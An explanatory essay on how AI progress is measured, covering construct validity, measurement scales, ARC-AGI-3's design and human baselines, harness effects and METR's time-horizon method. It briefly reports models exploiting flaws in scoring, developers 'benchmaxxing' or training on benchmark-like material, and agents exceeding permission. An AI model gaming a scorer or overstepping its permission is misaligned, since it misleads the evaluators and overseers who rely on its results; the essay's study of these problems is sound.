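# Measuring the Development of AI: Task Performance, Autonomy and Social Intelligence

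## What it means to measure the development of AI

Measuring the development of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning numbers or grades to AI systems to compare them with one another, with earlier systems and with humans. Developers use the results to judge which changes improve a model, and researchers use them to choose what to work on next. Regulators want them to check compliance and risk. Most systems now being tested are large language models, which learn from very large bodies of text and produce text in reply, and agents, which connect such a model to other software so that it can carry out a task over many steps.

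An AI system's electricity use and training time are easy to measure. No instrument measures how well it reasons, so testers have to infer this from its performance on chosen tasks, much as psychologists infer a person's intelligence from answers to test questions. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, classes such inferences as indirect measurement and also points out that a system can change with new data or further training, so a result may hold for only one version.

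### Construct, procedure and scale

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, philosophers have no settled definition of measurement, but most agree that it involves interacting with a concrete thing to represent aspects of it in abstract terms, such as numbers or classes. Measuring an AI system requires a construct, a procedure and a scale. The construct is the property that the testers want to measure, such as reasoning or autonomy, rather than the score. The procedure specifies which tasks they give the system, under what conditions, and how they score the results. The scale determines whether they can conclude only that one system is ahead or also by how much.

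The usual way to measure the development of AI is with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method used to compare systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes the construct of GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, as multi-step mathematical reasoning, its tasks as grade-school math word problems, and its score as the number of answers that exactly match the correct one.

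Turning a word like "reasoning" into a percentage score takes several decisions. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of AI evaluation, describes them with a scheme from the social sciences. People start from a background concept, the various things people mean by a word. They then settle on one explicit definition, the systematised concept, before designing an instrument to produce measurements. For example, some people call a system honest if it never states what is false, and others if it never states what it has reason to think false. A sincere mistake is dishonest only under the first definition, so a tester has to choose between the two to know what to test.

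Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the construct, meaning whatever the test is intended to measure. A test can lack validity because it covers too little of the construct or because its scores also depend on something else. Bean and colleagues give examples of both. AIME, a mathematics exam, bars calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, and a model that does well on it may still fail similar problems with larger numbers. Other benchmarks require a strict answer format, so a model that reasons correctly can lose marks for formatting.

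Bean and colleagues had 29 specialists read 445 articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, each of which introduced a language-model benchmark. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were of disputed concepts. About 59% of the benchmarks therefore had a contested definition or none. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *The Benchmark Trap* concludes that many benchmarks are largely useless or misleading because they lack validity or evidence of it. That seems too strong, because an article without a validation argument may still contain a good test, and reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 would be perfect agreement). A safer conclusion is that nearly half of the articles give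 readers no evidence that their benchmark is valid.

A human baseline is the result of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Bean and colleagues found a comparison with one in 32.4% of the articles they reviewed. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) objects that "human-level" claims depend on the benchmark and on the sample of people. For example, a score of 70% on a law exam might be higher than almost anyone without legal training would get, but lower than most practising lawyers would. The same lawyers would also score higher with a library and plenty of time than under a strict time limit.

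A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. A model may fail to multiply two very long numbers when it has to write the product directly, but succeed when the harness lets it run a calculator program. Both results are valid, but they describe different combinations of model and harness. A comparison between two models therefore needs to use the same harness for both or state clearly that each model ran in its own.

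### What a system can do, tends to do and does in use

A benchmark score usually measures capability, which is what a system can do when testers try to bring out its best performance. Testers write clear instructions, supply suitable tools and perhaps allow several attempts. A success that isn't due to luck or a leaked answer shows that the system has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers asked badly.

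Tendency is what a system does by default when it has several options and nobody steers it towards one. A system may be able to write a convincing lie or check its sources, for example, but rarely do either. Testers therefore need to measure how often a behaviour occurs in situations like those in which the system will run, rather than report its best attempt. The result depends largely on which situations they choose.

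Behaviour in use is what happens when people work with the system, with their own habits, deadlines and mistakes. Legal briefs are a useful example because Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reported in 2025 that generative models still routinely invented information in them. To measure capability, a tester tells the model to compare each citation with a database of cases. To measure tendency, the tester asks for a brief without mentioning checking and counts how often the model checks anyway. The number of false citations that reach a judge also depends on whether lawyers read the briefs they sign, so measuring it would require studying court records or working law firms. Perrier makes the more general point that measuring only the system can miss what arises from its interactions with users and organisations.

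These are easy to confuse. A developer does so by presenting a high exam score as proof of usefulness, or by treating a low rate of bad conduct in tests as proof that the system is incapable of it.

### The vertical axis of a progress chart

Charts of AI progress plot a score against time, and readers look at the slope. Whether the slope means anything depends on the type of scale. The psychophysicist S. S. Stevens published the most widely used classification of scales in 1946. An ordinal scale conveys only order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest), but on which the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 9 to 10. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal steps represent equal differences. Its zero point is arbitrary, however, so 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30; in Fahrenheit the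 same temperatures are 140 and 86. Ratio scales, such as kilograms and hours, have a true zero, so doubling is meaningful.

Perrier classes AI leaderboards as ordinal scales, which show that one model is better than another "but not by how much". Suppose one model's score on a benchmark of 100 mathematics problems rises from 40% to 50%, and another's rises from 85% to 95%. Each model solves ten more problems than before, but their mathematical ability may not have improved equally. The first might have solved its ten additional problems with a single new technique, while the second needed a different technique for each. The reverse is also possible. The scores rank the two models but do not show which improved more, or how fast either is improving.

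One response is to model the relation between score and ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does so with an S-shaped curve, on the reasoning that scores rise steadily with capability except where a benchmark is far too hard or far too easy. With the standard logistic curve, the formula is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark, and α a slope that reflects how widely the difficulty of its tasks is spread. Solved for C, the formula turns a score into the logarithm of the odds, that is, of the share of tasks solved divided by the share not solved. Both D and α cancel when one compares two gains on the same benchmark, so the example can be worked through directly.

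| Unit of progress | From 40% to 50% | From 85% to 95% | Larger gain ÷ smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Logarithm of the odds | 0.41 | 1.21 | 3 |
| Odds | 0.33 | 13.3 | 40 |

The upper gain is about three times the lower one on the logistic model, but forty times if we measure capability by the odds themselves, as in the last row. Rewriting the formula in terms of odds doesn't change the scores it predicts, so no benchmark result can support one version over the other.

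*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports a dispute among specialists in testing. Some hold that statements about odds, or their logarithms, are meaningful in themselves, so that one student's odds of a correct answer really can be twice another's. Others reply that the fitted scale is a convenience, because any transformation that preserves the order of the abilities gives an equally valid model. The reply seems right about ability in general. The odds of answering benchmark questions correctly are a meaningful quantity, but they measure performance on those questions, and inferring skill at mathematics from them raises the problem of construct validity.

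Other researchers look for units that have a meaning outside the test. One candidate is hours of skilled human work. This is the basis of the time horizon, the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate. Hours have a true zero, so their ratios are meaningful, but a system that completes tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as capable. A time horizon that doubles steadily appears as a steep curve on a linear axis and as a straight line on a logarithmic one.

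*On Measurement Scales Neither Ordinal Nor Interval* argues that the division into ordinal and interval scales is too coarse, and observes that psychologists, economists and medical researchers routinely take averages that break textbook rules. People can often say that one difference is bigger than another without being able to put a number on either. For example, a jump from random guessing to half marks on a hard exam is plausibly a larger change than a rise from 50% to 51%. Such comparisons are enough to describe advances roughly as large or small. But a claim that progress has sped up by some percentage needs an interval scale, and whoever makes it has to justify the choice of scale as well as the data.

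Sometimes two models cannot even be ranked. If model A is better at coding and model B is better at translation, neither may rank higher overall until someone decides how much each skill counts, as Perrier also notes.

### How the yardstick moved

The measures used to track AI have changed several times. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test based on typed conversation, in which a judge tries to tell the machine from a person. Over the following decades, researchers wrote programs that solved puzzles and played games, and chess became a stand-in for thinking. A game like chess is an unusually clean test because being good at it is nearly the same as winning, but it is less clear how much winning has to do with thinking in general. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo defeated the best players of Go, a more complex game, between 2015 and 2017.

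*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* traces fixed test sets from the late 1950s, through a dormant period in the 1970s, to wide popularity from the late 1980s. Machine-learning researchers put their test data on the internet for everyone to compete on, although statistical doctrine called for keeping it locked away. The method still worked well, especially in the 2010s with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. In 2015 a vision model classified objects better than the estimated human level. With language models, the competition then moved to school and professional exams, and GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam.

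Tests of agents give the system something to get done. Bean and colleagues mention a benchmark in which the system carries out shopping tasks, collected from real people, on a mock website. The system may take many routes, and a tester can check the outcome, such as whether the right item is in the basket. The harness matters more than it does with written questions, since it determines which actions are possible.

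At each stage, once machines could do a task well, many people stopped counting it as evidence of intelligence. This is known as the AI effect. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* notes that the news drew little attention when GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, whom the article cites, explains that people defend human distinctiveness by dismissing an ability as merely mechanical once they have to share it with machines.

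There is also a less psychological explanation. People who are strong at chess tend to have other intellectual gifts, so chess looked like a fair proxy for them. Deep Blue beat Kasparov but could do almost nothing else. Observers who then stopped using chess as a measure of general intelligence had learned something about its construct validity. This is hard to distinguish from moving the goalposts, but one sign is whether critics say in advance which result would change their minds.

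Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) have also become less demanding. According to Science News, the term at first meant a machine that could do any task a human can, including physical ones such as making coffee. Later definitions covered only tasks at a computer, and then only most of the economically valuable ones. The choice of definition has commercial consequences. Under the agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, an expert panel must verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI.

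### Designed tasks and conduct among others

OpenAI's charter, as Scientific American quotes it, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition combines performance on work, which people can turn into tasks and score, with autonomy, which concerns how a system acts when nobody directs it.

Researchers who favour designed tasks can point out that, as in an exam, every system gets the same tasks, other laboratories can repeat the test, and the right answers are known. David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Science News in early 2025 that the benchmarks companies report give reasonable information for comparing models with one another, but little about their capabilities in the real world. For these researchers, the remedy is tasks that are longer, more realistic and harder to prepare for.

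Their critics doubt that a designed task can be realistic, because the designer has already found the problem, made sure that it has a solution and decided what will count as success. Outside the test, as the same article observes, people often have to work out what the problem is and whether it can be solved, rank it against other problems, and know when to give up. They also do this alongside other people. A system that acts among people and other systems may exceed its permission, misread what a colleague wants or fail to notice its own error, and an answer key for a solitary task does not record these failures. These critics would therefore observe what a system does when left to act, and which people and systems it acts among.

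Observing AI systems outside designed tasks has its own drawbacks. No two situations are quite alike, results are hard to repeat, and observers may disagree about whether the system behaved well. These problems make it hard to compare this year's systems with last year's. How much this matters depends on how far success on designed tasks carries over to behavior outside them.

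## Performance on designed tasks and the comparison with people

A benchmark score depends on many decisions, few of which are visible from the score alone. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a good benchmark to follow from start to finish. The foundation published most of its decisions and later changed some of them, and within six months the best AI systems went from almost total failure to near-perfect scores.

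### How a benchmark is made

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the benchmark of the same name and describes how a small game studio tested 414 candidate games on people and kept 135. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but is not told what these actions do or how to win. The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go", so that general knowledge would help as little as possible. They also considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined.

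Next, the makers decide what counts as a correct answer. For mathematics questions, they write an answer key, which may contain mistakes. A game needs no key because its code detects when the player has won, but a player might win by luck. To limit this, the foundation had programs press keys at random for up to a million steps, and aimed for levels that random play solves no more than once in 10,000 tries. It was more lenient with opening levels, which serve as tutorials, and random play wins one of them about once in 355 tries.

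Most benchmarks then count correct answers. The foundation instead counts how many actions a player needs to finish each level, and compares this with a human baseline:

level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the baseline number of actions and a is the number the AI system took. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%; without the square it would score 50%. The foundation squares the ratio to penalise systems that try everything until something works. Unfinished levels score zero, later levels count for more than earlier ones, and no level can score more than 115%. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, a system can compute for any length of time before each move without losing marks.

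Whoever runs the systems must choose a harness, a prompt, and how much the model may reason. The foundation gives every model the same prompt of a few sentences, telling it that it is playing a game and should try to win. A full run can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so the testers stop a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. Official scores come from 55 unpublished games. The foundation reserves another 55 for a competition and has put 25 easier ones online to show people what the games are like.

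To set the human baseline, the foundation brought 486 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco and paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Ten people tried each game, all for the first time and for no more than 30 minutes. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of the ten finished every level. The foundation excluded the sessions of people who rushed from game to game without much effort.

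### What "human level" can mean

At the launch, ARC Prize (2026) summed up the results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure means that at least two people finished each game, but a typical person may well have got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

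A hypothetical example shows how both figures can be right. Ten people try a level. Six finish, in 20, 24, 30, 36, 48 and 60 actions, and four give up. An AI system that finishes in 32 actions beats seven of the ten people, but its score depends on whose result the testers use as the baseline.

| Human baseline | Actions | Score of the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the ten | 20 | 39% |
| Second-best of the ten | 24 | 56% |
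| Upper median of the six who finished | 36 | 115% (the maximum) |

The upper median is the middle finisher, or the slower of the two middle ones if the number of finishers is even. The system is well below "human level" in the second row and above it in the third, although it played the same game in both. The ten people average only 54% when scored against the upper median, because the four who gave up score zero.

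The foundation has used both of these last two baselines. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described the original baseline as the second-best of ten players, whereas the April version of the foundation's paper uses the upper median of those who finished. The new baseline is easier to match, so it should raise scores if it changes them at all. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25% to 0.50% and overtook Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%, so something else probably changed as well.

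Other benchmarks use different groups of people for comparison. *VISTA* (2026) compares AI systems with humans on three benchmarks of games and visual puzzles, and *Game2Player* (2026) does so on another benchmark.

| Benchmark | People | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 486 members of the public, ten per game | Upper-median number of actions among those who finished |
| AI GameStore | 106 people recruited online | Median score, set to 100 |
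| BabyVision | 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree | Share of correct answers |
| PlayerBench | 15 people who answered advertisements | Score on the first attempt at a game |

The test conditions also differ. People played PlayerBench in real time for at most ten minutes, while the models could pause the game at every step, so *Game2Player* treats the human scores as a reference for first-time play, not an upper bound. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), people had up to 60 minutes for each ARC-AGI-3 game, twice the foundation's limit, and had to think aloud as they played. The study analyses only the games they completed, which is sensible for finding out how people solve the games but would be a poor basis for judging how well people in general do.

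In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) grade AI systems on a common scale, according to the share of people each system outperforms.

| Level | Name | Performance required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
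| 4 | Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than all humans |

A narrow system has to reach a level on one task or a small set of tasks. A general one has to reach it on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues class Deep Blue as Exceptional but narrow, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as Superhuman but narrow. They put ChatGPT and its competitors of September 2023 on the lowest general level, Emerging, because they wrote short essays competently but were still weak at most other tasks. (A separate scale in the same paper grades autonomy.)

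The word "skilled" matters a great deal because, as with scores on a law exam, a system can beat almost all adults and still do worse than the median practitioner. The ladder also doesn't specify which tasks, or how many, a general system must pass, and Morris and colleagues deliberately propose no benchmark. The ladder fits ARC-AGI-3 rather badly, because the games are new to everyone who plays them and so there are no skilled players to compare a system with.

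Comparisons between AI and people also depend on the tools each can use. Hernández-Orallo, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, argues that people should take tests with the tools they normally use, since almost no one now writes without a spell checker. Morris and colleagues would decide case by case. For example, it makes little sense to judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has no modern safety aids, if most drivers have them. Tools can also favour the machine. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, could write and run its own programs while playing the test's games. It wrote a maze solver for one game and then added modules for combat and for moving guards. ARC Prize credits that result to the model and its tools together,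 because the human participants did not have so much as a scratch pad.

### Skill that developers can buy

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC series, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can give a system a high level of skill at almost any fixed task by using enough training data or building in enough human knowledge. Skill alone is therefore weak evidence of intelligence. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew beforehand and how much practice it had. Similarly, if two students get the same mark in a Latin exam, one after eight years of lessons and the other after eight weeks, most people would think the second student more gifted, even though the mark may accurately measure the Latin they both know.

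The history of game-playing programs supports him. Hernández-Orallo notes that programs succeeded at chess and Go with completely different methods, so the skill developers had built for one board game did not carry over even to another.

The objection matters to people who want to know how a system will handle tasks it wasn't trained for. A hospital that buys software to read X-rays has little reason to ask how many images the developer needed, provided the software works on new patients. Morris and colleagues draw on both sides. They would judge a system by what it can do rather than how it does it, but they require a general system to be able to learn new skills.

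ARC-AGI-3 applies Chollet's idea by counting actions. Each action gives the player some experience of an unfamiliar game, so a player who works out the rules quickly needs few actions. But the count includes only practice during the test. A model might have trained on millions of similar games beforehand, in which case its efficiency would partly reflect that training.

The foundation believes that this happened to its two earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which consist of static grid puzzles. Their official test puzzles are secret, so a model cannot memorise the answers. However, a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Millions of repetitions cover most of what a secret puzzle could contain. The foundation's evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. When the model received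 a puzzle as plain numbers, it wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 magenta. ARC puzzles use this colour code, but the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. The model had evidently learned from ARC material, which is unsurprising for puzzles that date from 2019. It is unknown how many points it gained from this.

Similar doubts arose about ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, when Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, almost four times the previous record of 7.8%. ARC Prize attributed the gain to better logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* pointed out that Anthropic had developed the model after the format of the games became public. It also reported results from Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In a puzzle with common mechanics,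 Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. One would expect these results from a model that had practised on such puzzles, but they are not proof, since Witness is a single benchmark and Anthropic has not explained the gain.

The wider evidence is mixed. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps secret. Developers are unlikely to have trained them on it, so some of their skill must carry over from elsewhere. But models that played a long strategy board game repeatedly showed little or no improvement from one attempt to the next. On Chollet's definition, the second finding counts more against the models, because he wants to measure improvement with practice. Epoch AI published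 both findings in August 2026, and neither covers GPT-6 Astra.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the unpublished games in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for models from every developer, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and OpenAI software condenses the conversation when it grows long. ARC Prize repeated the test at six reasoning-effort settings.

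| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly matters with the Provider Adapter. It matters a lot with the Standard harness, although not consistently, since the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. It seems that Astra could work out nearly all of the games, but that in the Standard harness it lost much of this understanding between moves.

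OpenAI had already found something similar with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to interpret the game again at each move. When OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while producing a sixth as much output.

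Astra's two scores are useful for different comparisons. The Standard harness treats all models alike, so Astra's 62.7% is the figure to compare with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Many reports compared that 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% instead, and TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage did so. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the participants in San Francisco remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier and nobody regarded this as outside help. ARC Prize partly disagrees, holding that a future AGI should also be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

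A harness can also give too much help. The foundation describes one from Duke University, whose makers had seen some of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. Much of the skill in the first game came from the people who wrote the harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet's rule, which excludes harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark and allows general settings available to every customer. He accepts that developers will then use different settings, as long as they report them and the cost.

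With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize concludes that the model has surpassed human parity in action efficiency, although the benchmark's makers had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency. But the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while the foundation paid its participants about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize declines to call Astra an AGI because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

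Researchers also disagree about what the games measure. The foundation says it meant to test reasoning, not perception. But people see the grid as a picture, while OpenAI's post says models receive each frame as text. *DiG-bench* (2026) tests whether this difference matters with five new games that mimic the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games in short strings of text. In these versions, people no longer had their advantage in the number of steps. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* goes further and claims that perception, not planning, governs performance on the benchmark.

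The foundation answers that Opus 4.6 reached 97.1% on one game without any change to how it received the frames, so it must have been able to read them. But a result from one game with a hand-made strategy shows only that the model could read the frames, which may still have been hard. The text games are also inconclusive, because some of the original puzzles are spatial and do not translate exactly into text. On balance, the wide gap in March 2026 probably reflected some difference in perception as well as in reasoning.

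### Steep curves and low ceilings

Each ARC benchmark has stayed difficult for less time than the one before. The winner of the first competition on ARC-AGI-1, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles, and the best competition score in 2024 was 53.5%. Opus 5 reached 97.5% in July 2026. On ARC-AGI-2, the winning competition entry of 2025 scored 24%, and Opus 5 scored 90.4%. Competition entries and commercial models run under different conditions, so these figures do not form a single trend, but scores have clearly risen. Even in the Standard harness, scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about half a year.

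Scores also rose sharply on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) put the best score at its launch in July 2025 at about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave the new model's score as 98%. The two figures come from slightly different sets of problems, because in June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. When an answer key is wrong, correct answers are marked as wrong, and a model whose answer matches the key may have made the same mistake as the problem's author.

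Part of the steepness comes from how people select the tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that every version of ARC aims to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". If a benchmark consists of things current models cannot do, scores will start near zero, however capable the models are at everything else, and can then only stay there or rise. The rise is useful evidence that one particular weakness has shrunk, but it doesn't measure how fast AI is improving in general. Nor does the low starting score measure how far AI is from people in general.

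Once scores approach the maximum, a benchmark can no longer distinguish good models from better ones. Morris and colleagues suggest a "living benchmark", to which people keep adding tasks they have agreed on. This keeps the test hard, but scores from different years are difficult to compare unless the testers rerun the older models.

### The case for benchmarks

One argument for still trusting benchmarks is that people found most of these faults by using them. OpenAI, for example, found the problem with the official harness by reading public gameplay logs. ARC Prize then began to report results from both harnesses, with the conditions and cost next to each score.

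A fixed test can also show that its makers' predictions were wrong. ARC Prize had predicted that even an AI system able to solve the games would need many more actions than a person, but Astra needed fewer. There was little room to dispute this result because ARC Prize had set a baseline and a formula before the systems improved.

Epoch AI argues that a good benchmark shows more than whether AI can do a specific task, and it designs some of its own to answer broader questions. For instance, to find out how far skill carries over, it compared how well models write software in common and rare programming languages. The models did nearly as well in the rare languages, though they must have seen far fewer examples of them. Epoch AI also warns of "benchmaxxing", in which developers raise benchmark scores while their models lag behind in the abilities the benchmarks are supposed to measure. Detecting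 this requires comparing results on several tests, at least some of which the developers have not seen.

This creates a conflict between secrecy and repeatability. Anyone can repeat a test if its tasks are published, but developers can also train on them. If the tasks are secret, outsiders have to take the testers' word for the result. As a compromise, the foundation publishes 25 games, along with recordings and its testing code, and withholds the games it uses for scoring. Testing a commercial model still exposes the secret games, because the foundation has to send them to the developer's own servers.

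## Single scales of general capability

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to almost the maximum within six months, so the benchmark is of little use for tracking progress before or after that. To measure progress over many years, researchers need a scale on which both weak and strong models get a meaningful score. METR and Epoch AI have built the two best-known scales of this kind. METR rates a model by how many hours the tasks it can complete take humans, while Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one index.

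### Tasks timed on people

METR first measures how long each task takes people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times, so the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. One very slow person therefore affects the result less than with an ordinary average.

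Each model then makes six attempts at every task. Software scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of solving the task. METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time people need for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how much the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. When t = h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

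The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing this by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings shorter than 4 hours. This is about a fifth as long, or about 48 minutes.

| Time a person needs | Model's predicted chance of success |
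|---|---|
| 16 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 8 minutes | 95% |
| 71 seconds | 99% |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), in which METR introduced the method, found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% ones. But the slope varies between models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, a ratio of almost eleven, which implies a slope of about 0.4. The 50% horizon was a record at the time, but the 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models.

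The time horizon measures how hard a task is. People often mistake it for the length of time that a system can work on its own, but AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A long task also has to be a single piece of work. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel in an hour. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous ones.

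### From thirty seconds to a working week

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the horizon of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, as about 30 seconds. The first five rows of the following table come from METR's January 2026 revision, which enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 (METR, 2026). The last row comes from Lee.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Upper bound ÷ lower bound |
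|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours | 3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | 3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours | 13 |

In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its statistical model. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file, gives 4.9 hours as the later figure for Opus 4.5, so the correction was small compared with the interval.

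The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. Lee reports that David Rein of METR urged readers to take seriously the warning that the measurement is "extremely noisy". In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, and warned that measurements with its existing tasks were unreliable above 16 hours.

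METR also estimates how long the horizon of the leading models takes to double. Its 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. The January 2026 revision gave 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A horizon that doubles every 196 days, METR's figure for the whole period since 2019, grows 3.6-fold in a year. One that doubles every 131 days grows sevenfold, and one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold.

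Part of the apparent speed-up came from the choice of tasks. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. With the new ones, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. It considers the new collection better overall, but acknowledges that the change slightly altered what it was measuring.

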